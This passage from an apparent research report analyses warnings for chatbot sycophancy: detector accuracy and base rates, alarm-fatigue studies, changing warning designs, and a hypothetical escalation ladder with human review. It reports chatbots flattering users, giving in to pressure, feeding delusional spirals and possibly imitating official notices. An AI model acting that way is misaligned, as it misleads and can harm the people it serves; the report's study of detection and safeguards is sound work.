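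PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a detector flags 90% of sycophantic replies and 10% of harmless ones. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, 1,000 replies include 20 sycophantic ones and 980 harmless ones. The detector flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the 980, so only 18 of its 116 warnings, about 16%, are correct. The table shows what this detector would do for someone who gets 30 replies a day.

| Sycophantic share of replies | Warnings per day | Correct warnings per day | False warnings per day | PPV |
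|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 16% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 50% | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 90% |

If sycophancy is rare, the user sees five or six false warnings for every correct one. In the middle row, the user gets five warnings a day, and only about half are correct. If sycophancy is common, nearly all the warnings are correct, but they appear on half of all replies. The user then sees 2,700 warnings in six months and has many chances to get used to them, and an indicator that is lit half the time is little more informative than a static banner.

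A more accurate detector would help, but the improvement would have to be large. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, then for 90% of warnings to be correct (a PPV of 90%), the detector would have to catch 90% of the sycophantic replies while flagging only about one in 500 harmless ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV.

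No company seems to have published how often its chatbot's everyday replies are sycophantic, so it is hard to tell which row is most realistic. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite verdict. Depending on the model, 5% to 56% of replies switched to the user's side. None of the eight commercial models switched in more than 17.5% of replies.

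But people don't state a preference in every message. If one reply in five followed a message that did, and the model gave in 10% of the time, 2% of all replies would be sycophantic in this sense. Other flattery, such as undeserved praise, would add to that. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models talk to simulated users who pressed for agreement, and found sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations. It used scenarios chosen as likely to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary use should produce less.

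The rate must also vary between users. In Jiang and colleagues' data, models gave in on 32% of questions about relationships but only 7% of questions about the environment. The same detector's warnings could be mostly right for someone asking about a breakup and mostly wrong for someone asking about recycling.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People usually respond to an unreliable alarm some of the time. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

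If chatbot users did the same, they would heed about 16% of the warnings in the table's top row. Since they couldn't tell which ones were correct, they would heed a correct warning about once every 12 days. In the bottom row, they would heed about 12 correct warnings a day, if they didn't get used to the warnings.

Matching is a poor strategy when ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time, while someone who always responds is right 75% of the time. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that, in choices with money at stake, many people who match probabilities recognize the better strategy once someone describes it. A sycophancy warning might therefore work better with a simple rule, such as always asking for the other side's view before sending an angry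 message.

Matching also requires some idea of how accurate the alarm is, and chatbot users seldom get one. If they liked the flattery and mistook half of the correct warnings for false alarms, a detector whose warnings were right 50% of the time would seem right only 25% of the time.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose problems. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was right less than about 70% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how accurate sycophancy warnings need to be.

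The main difficulty is that reliability in this sense also counts the times an alarm is correctly silent. The detector in the table classifies 90% of replies correctly in every row, so it passes the 70% mark even where 84% of its warnings are wrong. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75%. A detector that correctly classified 75% of sycophantic replies and 75% of harmless ones would just reach that threshold, but if 10% of replies were sycophantic, only a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

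The threshold should also depend on how well people can spot sycophancy without a warning. Most of the novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell a compliant chatbot from a corrective one, so even a mediocre detector might improve on their own judgment. The kind of error matters too. In one monitoring task, people still benefited from an alarm system that was right 68.75% of the time and whose errors were missed problems, although they worked harder and did worse on a second task.

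An unreliable aid can also do harm because people keep using it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people may depend on such an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. A chatbot user might discard good advice because of a false warning, or accept flattery because no warning appeared.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which means responding to an alarm, from reliance, which means taking its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, false alarms weakened compliance, as expected, but also weakened reliance. Missed problems seemed to weaken only reliance, as expected.

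Users can most safely trust an unflagged reply when sycophancy is rare. In the table's top row, only about one unflagged reply in 440 is sycophantic. In the bottom row, one in ten is, and that rate was enough to make catastrophic spirals more common in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

### What tornado warnings add

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States turn out to be false, so they offer a test of false alarms outside the laboratory. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the share of false warnings in each area. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado were 12% to 29% higher, after adjusting for other differences. This suggests that false alarms made people slower or less likely to take shelter.

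Survey results are more reassuring. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published survey results from more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. People's estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. The casualty figures deserve more weight because they reflect what people did rather than what they said they would do. Even in those data, though, a higher rate of false alarms seems to have weakened the response to warnings without coming close to ending it.

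People presumably put up with so many false tornado warnings because ignoring a correct one can kill them. The same reasoning applies to smaller risks. If checking a flagged reply takes a minute and prevents an hour of trouble whenever the reply really was sycophantic, heeding the warnings saves time overall as long as more than one in 60 is correct. If the chatbot has only overpraised a limerick, checking may not be worth a minute even if every warning is correct. The error rate at which sycophancy warnings become useless therefore depends on how much harm the flagged replies could do, and a detector that flagged only replies with serious consequences could be wrong more often and still be useful.

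### How accurate sycophancy detectors are

The detector in the table is invented, but one published detector performs close to it on a fairly easy test. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric that a language model uses to score conversations for sycophancy. To test it, they had another model answer each of 50 requests for advice in six styles. For five of the styles, which ranged from warm to blunt, they told the model to reach the conclusion that the evidence supported. For the sixth, they told it to praise the user and agree regardless of the evidence. The detector flagged 41 of the 50 flattering replies (82%) and 18 of the 250 others (7%).

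With those error rates, 19% of warnings would be correct if 2% of replies were sycophantic, 56% if 10% were, and 92% if half were. Real flattery is often subtler than replies written to flatter, so a detector would probably miss more of it. But some of the 18 false positives may have been correct, since the model could have flattered despite its instructions.

Jiang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The best of their standard detectors averaged 70%, and none did much better than guessing on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. Training on more models helped, and a detector trained on all nine open models reached 79% on OpenAI's models, which were not in its training data. But if the scores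 for sycophantic and harmless replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 79% would have to flag about 55% of harmless replies to catch 90% of sycophantic ones.

The test was harder than a chatbot company's task would be. The detectors saw only the reply, and the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference. A company could show its detector the whole conversation. It could also ask the model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the answers, as Jiang and colleagues did to label their data. That would take extra computing for every reply but would test directly whether the user's opinion had changed the answer.

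Accuracy figures can also mislead when sycophancy is more common in the test than in everyday use. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, reports that its automated judge caught 81% of the sycophantic replies in a sample of 50 labelled by people, and that 83% of the judge's sycophancy flags were correct. These percentages imply that 31 of the 50 replies were sycophantic and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19, a false-positive rate of 26%. If only 10% of replies were sycophantic and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

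For the same reason, if a company made its chatbot less sycophantic, a smaller share of its warnings would be correct. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, the share of conversations with sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%. If their detector made errors at the same rates as in the test of six styles, the share of correct warnings would fall from 81% to 27%. Users would then have more reason to ignore the warnings, even though the chatbot would be better for them.

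### Courtesy that looks like flattery

Many false positives come from detectors that treat warmth as a sign of sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took human-written comments from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. All of the comments said the poster had behaved badly. A language model rewrote them more courteously, for example by acknowledging the poster's point of view, and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. Standard measures of social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewritten comment as validating the poster or as more positive than the original.

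The rewriting instructions asked for signs of listening, which count as validation under the measure's definition, so it is unsurprising that the measure detected them. But a warning based on this measure would tell users to distrust replies that had just told them they were wrong.

Those replies may also be the criticism users are most likely to accept. Isley and colleagues asked 200 people to compare original comments with courteous rewrites. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on average, and they thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. The preference was just as clear among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. Participants were only predicting a stranger's reaction, and nobody checked whether any poster listened. Still, a warning that discouraged people from taking in tactful criticism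 would work against its own purpose.

Detectors can do better than this. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached the conclusion the evidence supported and the other sided with the user regardless. A validation measure from ELEPHANT, an earlier sycophancy test, flagged all 50 evidence-based replies and 48 of the sycophantic ones, so its flags didn't help tell the two kinds apart. The team's own detector flagged none of the evidence-based replies and 48 of the sycophantic ones.

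Researchers also disagree about which replies count as sycophantic. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) exempt polite openings such as "I understand why you might think that" if a correction follows. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if its opening is affirming enough to make someone looking for confirmation feel validated, even if a correction follows. A reply that began "That's a really thoughtful question, and I can see why you'd believe it" before correcting the user might pass the first test and fail the second. The first set of instructions also tells graders who are in doubt to lean towards sycophancy if the reply validates a false premise at all. That makes sense for researchers who don't want to miss cases, but in a chatbot it would produce more false alarms.

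### When changing an answer is correct

A chatbot that changes its answer after a user objects may be giving in, or it may have learned something. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In one, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In the other, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then changes its answer to Bruch when the user supplies a note about Max Bruch's concerto. A detector that looked only for changed answers would flag both.

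Pulipaka and colleagues reran an older test that counts any switch between a right and a wrong answer after a challenge, in either direction, as sycophancy. With a modern grading model, the test flagged 40 of 400 exchanges. Half of these flags were false. In nine exchanges, the chatbot had correctly fixed a mistake, and in another 11, it had kept a correct answer but the grading model misread the wording as a change. With an older grading model, the test flagged 93 exchanges for the same chatbot answers.

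A detector that reads a model's internal activity might respond to any change in the model's answer, whether or not the user gave a good reason for it. Ma and colleagues found that the components involved in giving in to pressure overlap substantially with those involved in responding to evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reached a similar conclusion by removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models then gave in less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

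To tell the two apart, a detector has to judge the user's reason. This is feasible when the user supplies a passage about Max Bruch, but much harder when someone who has asked about a quarrel adds, "I forgot to say that she's done this to me twice before." If that is true, the chatbot should probably take it into account. But neither the chatbot nor the detector can check it, and a user who wants support has a motive to remember such details.

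### Advice without an agreed right answer

Engineers can measure a smoke alarm's false-positive rate because they can check whether there was a fire, but people often disagree about whether a reply giving personal advice was too kind. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants judged that the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time, contrary to both the forum's top comment and an AI model's verdict. If a detector treated the forum's verdict as the truth and flagged replies that sided with such posters, every warning would be correct by the forum's standard, but an average participant would consider about 27 in 100 false.

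When three trained raters scored conversations for sycophancy on Pulipaka and colleagues' four-point scale, pairs of raters gave the same score only a little over half the time, though they were rarely more than a point apart. Reasonable people will therefore often dispute warnings that depend on the difference between a pass and a mild failure.

More data wouldn't remove this uncertainty. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that get a warning, so if people can't agree on which replies are harmless, the rate depends on whose judgment the company uses. A company could measure its rate against a panel's majority verdict and report how often the panel split. But a user who disagrees with the majority would still see some "correct" warnings as false alarms.

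One way around the problem is to test whether a model's answers are consistent instead of whether they are true. Isley and colleagues compared how much blame a model assigned when the user told the story and when a neutral narrator did. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the user was really to blame. On average, three recent commercial models favored the user no more in one version than in the other. But the average can hide shifts in opposite directions, and a model that is too lenient with everyone would pass. A consistency test can give a detector a clear false-positive rate, but only for sycophancy that depends on who tells the story.

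### Correct warnings that are no use

A warning can be correct and still not be worth the interruption. If a chatbot calls a user's holiday photo stunning, a detector may be right to flag the praise, but the warning is a nuisance alarm because the user doesn't need to do anything about it. Suppose half of all warnings are correct and a quarter of those concern something that matters. Then only one warning in eight is useful, and users who respond in proportion to how often warnings are useful, rather than how often they are correct, would ignore seven in eight.

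Even a slanted reply may leave the user better off. In the *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet its advice still improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. A warning about the slant would have been correct, but users who responded by ignoring the advice would have lost that improvement.

The choices in that experiment, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, had little to do with the participants' self-image. The result may therefore not hold for quarrels, where Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected how people judged themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that users learn to allow for a chatbot's usual slant and are swayed mainly when it flatters them more than they expect. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved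 further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. If the explanation is right, warnings about everyday flattery would add little to what experienced users already allow for. A detector might be more useful to them if it warned only when a reply was unusually flattering for that chatbot.

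## Whether changing a warning's appearance keeps it effective

Even a sycophancy detector that was nearly always right would have to warn people repeatedly, and people get used to correct warnings too. In the brain-imaging experiments, people got used to polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, more slowly than to unchanging ones. But this helps users only if they also keep acting on the warnings.

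### What changes and what stays fixed

A warning's new look has to differ enough from earlier ones for users to notice. A team at Brigham Young University began with 12 ways of altering a computer warning. According to Vance and colleagues, the team kept the four that best held attention in a brain scanner and used them in its five-day experiment.

An experiment on phones used 16 versions of a single warning. Half were still, and the other half moved as they appeared, for example by flipping over, swinging or pulsing. The version changed at random from one showing to the next, but each participant saw only four versions for four days, then moved on to another four.

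Designers can also rearrange a warning. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which the option buttons randomly changed places. People ignored the warning less often in risky situations, perhaps mainly because the change interrupted their clicking habit.

Some parts of a warning have to stay the same so that users recognize who is warning them and about what. A chatbot company would probably keep the main sentence, an icon and the warning's place on the screen. It also can't vary a feature that carries meaning. If amber on an ambient indicator means one-sided replies, the company can't use amber at other times just for novelty.

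A permanent banner is always on screen, so its appearance could change with each conversation or each day instead of each showing. Changing it mid-conversation would be more noticeable but would distract people who were reading.

### Three weeks of warnings on phones

Vance and colleagues had 134 students install, try and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks on their own Android phones. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's, so that participants would think some apps might be unsafe. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were worrying: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested one of these four, and participants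 had to pass a quiz on them before starting. The researchers counted a rejection as adherence.

The analysis covered 102 students who took part on at least seven days. Of these, 55 saw a warning that always looked the same and 47 saw one that kept changing. The students saw just under five warnings each per weekday, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

Both groups began by heeding 87% of the risky warnings. By the end, that had fallen to 55% for the group with the unchanging warning and 76% for the group with the changing one.

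The researchers' statistical model gives an idea of what happened in between. The table shows the adherence its coefficients imply for a typical participant, leaving out the effect of breaks.

| Time | Warnings seen | Unchanging warning | Changing warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 89% | 91% |
| End of week 1 | 24 | 81% | 88% |
| End of week 2 | 47 | 69% | 85% |
| End of week 3 | 71 | 54% | 81% |

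The model slightly overestimates the effectiveness of the changing warning, which actually ended at 76%. But its estimates suggest that the gap opened gradually, so a one-week trial would have found a much smaller benefit.

If both declines continued at the same pace, adherence to the changing warning would fall to 54% after about 180 warnings, or eight weeks, so the new looks would only have delayed the decline by about five weeks. Adherence might instead level off well above 54%, and three weeks of data isn't enough to determine which would happen.

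Breaks also helped. The odds that a participant would heed a risky warning were about twice as high when it was the first in a day or more. This recovery was no greater for the warning whose appearance changed.

Because nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, they may have concluded that they could safely ignore the warnings. That would explain some of the decline in both groups but not the gap between them. However, two things that chatbot users lack made it easier for participants to heed the warnings. Participants knew exactly which four phrases to look for, and their instructions said that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

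### Making people handle the text

Another approach is to stop people from continuing until they have dealt with the important part of a warning. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs in *Your Attention Please* (2013). One required people to drag the mouse pointer across the key text before the risky button would work, and another required them to retype the text. Others made them wait while an animation drew their attention to it.

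The researchers first tested the designs on people who had not seen them before. A game website appeared to need a new browser plug-in, but the installation box gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft". Of the people shown the ordinary box, 61% installed the plug-in anyway, compared with 32% of those who had to retype the publisher's name first.

Most of the people in that 32% had read the misspelled name. Of the 31 who installed the program after retyping the name, 23 could later pick the misspelled version from a list. In pilot tests, people who spotted the misspelling and continued anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Users who notice a chatbot's flattery may likewise feel able to see through it and continue the conversation.

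Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then put the designs through the repetition test described earlier. The key text in each box was a running count of boxes dismissed, which nobody needed to read, until it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with a plain box noticed the change at once. With the designs that forced people to wait or interact, between 44% and 74% obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared, and retyping worked best.

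Highlighting the text in yellow on black worked well when people first saw it, and only 39% installed the suspicious program. After heavy repetition, it did no better than the plain box, and 15% of people obeyed the instruction. A striking colour that never changes therefore seems to offer little protection against habituation.

A year later, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues) varied the number of repetitions. With more repetitions, people were less likely to notice the text in the plain box, but not in the two designs that made them interact with it. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with the plain box and the dragging design, and the result held up only partly. The table gives the share of people who obeyed the new instruction the first time, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues report for both experiments.

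| Boxes seen before the change | Plain box, original | Dragging, original | Plain box, replication | Dragging, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, dragging lost about a third of its effect over 20 boxes, though it still did more than twice as well as the plain box. The median time participants spent on the last box before the change was 32 seconds for those who had seen one box and under five seconds for those who had seen 20. Some had probably learned to make the movement without reading.

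In a second experiment with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues paid participants a few cents for each properly signed message they opened, but took away the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown sender. The share of choices that went against the warning was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with the bonus than without it. In this experiment, dragging cancelled nearly all of the harm done by 20 repetitions, so the evidence on how well the effect of dragging lasts is mixed. The effect of the bonus is harder to reproduce in a chatbot, because someone who accepts undeserved praise may never find out how it harmed them.

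All these repetition tests lasted minutes, and the participants' only task was to deal with the boxes. Forced interaction also takes time. Dragging added three or four seconds even after practice, a delay that might be acceptable once a week but not if a warning appears under every tenth reply.

### Rotating tools and cigarette warnings

People can also leave a product whose warnings annoy them. *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2018) studied attrition in HabitLab, a free browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. HabitLab has 27 tools, including a visible timer, a ten-second wait before a page opens and a filter that hides the news feed. Each tool does something different, so rotating them is a much bigger change than altering a warning's appearance.

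In the first experiment, 217 new users alternated between periods with one fixed tool per site and periods when HabitLab picked a tool at random on each visit. With a fixed tool, time on the site grew by an estimated 25% for each extra day of use. With rotation, people spent about 96 seconds a day on a site instead of 146, a 34% reduction.

But rotation also led more people to quit. After a week, 68% of users who started with a fixed tool still had HabitLab running, compared with 39% of those who started with rotation. As Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge, rotation may therefore have looked more effective partly because users whom the tools weren't helping had quit.

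A second experiment lasted 70 days and confirmed that more people quit when all the default tools rotated than when there was only one. But it measured only quitting, and the first experiment compared effectiveness over periods of no more than a week, so HabitLab doesn't show that rotation keeps working for months.

If users can turn a sycophancy warning off, enough of them might do so to cancel out the benefit of changing its appearance. As an illustration, if adherence were the same as at the end of the phone experiment and users turned the warning off at HabitLab's rates, a changing warning would protect about 30% of the original users (76% of the 39% who kept it on), and an unchanging one about 37% (55% of 68%). The phone experiment can't show whether this would happen, because students earned course credit and up to $40 for taking part.

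Explaining the changes made users less likely to quit. In a third experiment, with 93 people, some users saw a short message with each new tool, naming it and reminding them that HabitLab rotates its tools. Over a week, 21% of them quit, compared with 56% of those who got no message, and the tools worked about equally well for both groups. A chatbot company could tell users that the warning's design will change occasionally and why. In BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers behind the phone experiment, says the difficulty is finding variations that make people "pay attention without being annoyed".

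Users who stay may still choose gentler tools. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, analysed the logs of more than 8,000 HabitLab users and found that they typically began with demanding tools and moved towards easier ones. Those users had asked for help with their habits, so chatbot users who never asked for a sycophancy warning would presumably choose the mildest setting sooner.

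Research on cigarette warnings covers a much longer period. A person who smokes 20 cigarettes a day may handle a pack more than 7,000 times a year, which is closer to how often people see a chatbot banner than anything in the phone experiment. Sara Hitchman and colleagues surveyed smokers in Canada and the United States between 2002 and 2011, while the warnings in both countries stayed the same. The warnings became less effective in both countries. Canada's picture warnings declined more, probably because they were new when the surveys began, but they remained more effective than the American text warnings throughout.

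Canada had 16 warnings in circulation and the United States had four, so smokers in both countries regularly saw different ones. The decline suggests that people can get used to a whole set, and that regulators have to replace the set as well as rotate the warnings within it. The European Union's rules provide three sets of picture warnings, and manufacturers switch to another set each year.

There is less evidence that replacing old warnings with new ones is enough to restore their effect. Smokers noticed cigarette warnings more after Britain introduced new ones in 2003 and after Australia did in 2006. But Britain's new warnings were also much larger, and Australia's had pictures for the first time. These findings also come from surveys in which smokers reported their own attention and thoughts.

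### When variety becomes familiar

A company could run out of warning designs that still get attention, especially if it reused old ones. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new warning design made people more alert, but they became habituated again when the familiar design returned. A chatbot banner that alternated between blue and grey might therefore soon work little better than one that was always grey.

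An AI model could produce new warning designs indefinitely, but if genuine warnings kept changing, even careful users would find them harder to recognize because they would lose appearance as a clue. People are already bad at telling real warnings from fake ones. In an experiment by Sharek and colleagues, also cited by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, most participants clicked "OK" on both real and fake pop-up warnings, although the fakes looked different.

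A chatbot writes most of what is on the screen, so its own replies could imitate official notices. A reply might include a line such as "Balance check passed", and a user who had seen a dozen warning designs could take it for another one. Showing warnings in a fixed position outside the conversation, where the model's replies can't appear, would help more than using any particular colour.

### What a new look can't restore

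Changing a warning's design gets people to look at it again but gives them no new reason to believe it or act on it. In the phone experiment, adherence to the warning started at 87%, so the changing version only had to maintain a large effect. The sycophancy banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were, even in the first conversation. If a company kept such a banner as noticeable for six months as it was on the first day, it would therefore preserve very little effect.

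If users have stopped trusting a detector's warnings because most of them are wrong, a new design may get users to read a few more, but each mistaken warning will give them another reason to ignore the detector.

### Quoting the flattery

A triggered warning could change in content as well as appearance by quoting the chatbot's sentence that triggered it. For example, it might read, "The chatbot called your message to your sister 'completely fair'. It has heard only your side." This would tell users something new each time and let them judge whether the warning was right.

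The label experiments described earlier don't show whether this works. Ibrahim and colleagues used fixed wording, and Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the chatbot had written anything to quote.

In the phone experiment, the list of permissions changed from app to app in both groups, yet adherence to the warning with the unchanging look fell to 55%. New content doesn't help people who have stopped reading the warning. A quotation would probably also need a changing design, or some action that makes users engage with the text.

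That action would need careful design. Retyping was the best way to make people notice a misspelled publisher, but retyping "completely fair" would make users repeat the compliment to themselves. Writing one sentence about how their sister would describe the quarrel might help them more, because it would direct their attention to what the chatbot had left out.

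## When to warn quietly and when to interrupt

Few users would write a sentence about the other person's side of a quarrel every time a detector flagged a reply as sycophantic, so companies have to decide which conversations justify an interruption and which call for a quieter warning. Hospitals have tried grading alarms by severity and delaying them.

### Graded and delayed alarms in hospitals

In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose prescribing systems used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. One hospital graded its alerts by severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

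The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the graded system didn't let clinicians go ahead with the most dangerous combinations. Moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Clinicians accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with grading and 10% at the one without. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the difference suggests that people take moderately severe alerts more seriously when trivial ones look different.

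Grading warnings by severity works only if the top grade is rare and usually right. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's system had classed as very severe, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Nearly half the alerts were for two types of blood thinner prescribed together. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable.

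Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm removes alarms for problems that go away without help. In 2009, Matthias Görges and colleagues reported on 1,214 alarms they recorded during 200 hours in an intensive care unit. Staff ignored 41% of the alarms, and another 36% were ineffective. The researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. They didn't test the delays on patients, and alarms for real emergencies would also have sounded 14 or 19 seconds late.

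A chatbot can wait for more replies before warning the user. If it flatters someone once and then gives balanced advice, the problem has gone away without a warning.

### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder combines grading and delay. Weak evidence gets a quiet response, and a more intrusive one follows only if the evidence passes a set threshold. No company seems to have published one for sycophancy. The ladder below is hypothetical, uses illustrative numbers, and assumes a detector that checks every reply.

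| Response | What triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log | One flagged reply | Ten more replies, after which the flag no longer counts |
| Ambient indicator | Three flags in the last ten replies | One flag or none in the last ten |
| Triggered warning | Five flags in the last ten | Two flags or fewer; the indicator stays on |
| Blocking warning | Seven flags in the last ten, and the user is growing more certain or about to act | The user answers it; the triggered warning stays until its own limit |
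| Change in the chatbot's replies | The flags continue after the user has answered a blocking warning | Twenty replies in a row without a flag |
| Human review | Signs of danger to someone's life, even in one message | A reviewer decides that the risk is low |

Each of the two quieter displays turns off at a lower flag count than the count that turns it on. Otherwise, a conversation moving between four and five flags would turn the warning on and off repeatedly, and the user would see many warnings for a single episode. Similarly, once the user has answered the blocking warning, it shouldn't return until the count has fallen below five and risen again.

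Changing the chatbot's replies arguably belongs much lower on the ladder of interventions. Unlike a warning, it doesn't require the user's attention, so there is nothing to get used to. *The Silicon Mirror* describes a system that keeps a running risk score and gives the model stronger instructions against sycophancy as the user applies more pressure. In its tests, sycophancy fell from 46.0% to 14.2% of replies with a Gemini model and from 9.6% to 1.4% with a Claude model.

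The argument for waiting is that the detector may be wrong. A false warning takes a moment of the user's time, but a false correction may make the chatbot argue against a sound plan, and the user won't know why. A company could reduce that risk by starting with small changes, such as asking the model to mention the other person's view, and leaving firm disagreement for later.

The last step already exists for some dangers, in two OpenAI processes that are not meant for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that seems serious, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short message that includes none of the conversation.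 For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers can escalate a flagged conversation or dismiss it.

Human review is necessary because automated flags are often wrong, even about serious matters. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model with a strict cutoff to flag users' suicidal and violent thoughts in conversations, then checked every flagged message themselves. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. A company that contacted relatives or the police based on such flags alone would often be acting on a mistake.

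### What distinguishes a loop from a kind reply

Moore and colleagues studied what happens in delusional spirals by collecting 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

These figures don't show how well such markers would identify a loop, because the researchers had no ordinary conversations for comparison. One marker, restating what the user said, appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and a detector that counted it would again flag courtesy as flattery.

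How a conversation develops may be more informative. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The analysis can't show whether such messages kept people talking or people who were already absorbed were more likely to prompt them, but a detector could use the pattern either way.

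*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) proposes measuring both the direction and the level of risk across a chatbot's replies. For looping, the direction might be a user's move from "could this be right?" to "I have to tell the authorities". In *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, however, alarms based on trends and personal limits sounded relatively often, although they detected more of patients' problems.

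A detector must also keep track of earlier conversations. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' data had 14 messages, about seven of them from the chatbot. A few very long conversations raised the average to 82. If the count restarted with each new chat, half the conversations would end before the chatbot had given ten replies.

*DelusionEval* (2026) found the same problem in chatbots newer than GPT-4o. When tested on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, the chatbots still showed behavior typical of such spirals.

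### How many flags to wait for

The invented detector used earlier, which flags 90% of sycophantic replies and 10% of harmless ones, can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of waiting. Suppose someone gets 30 replies a day, or 900 a month, and all replies are harmless in ordinary conversation. During a loop, about 80% are sycophantic, so the detector flags roughly 75% of all replies.

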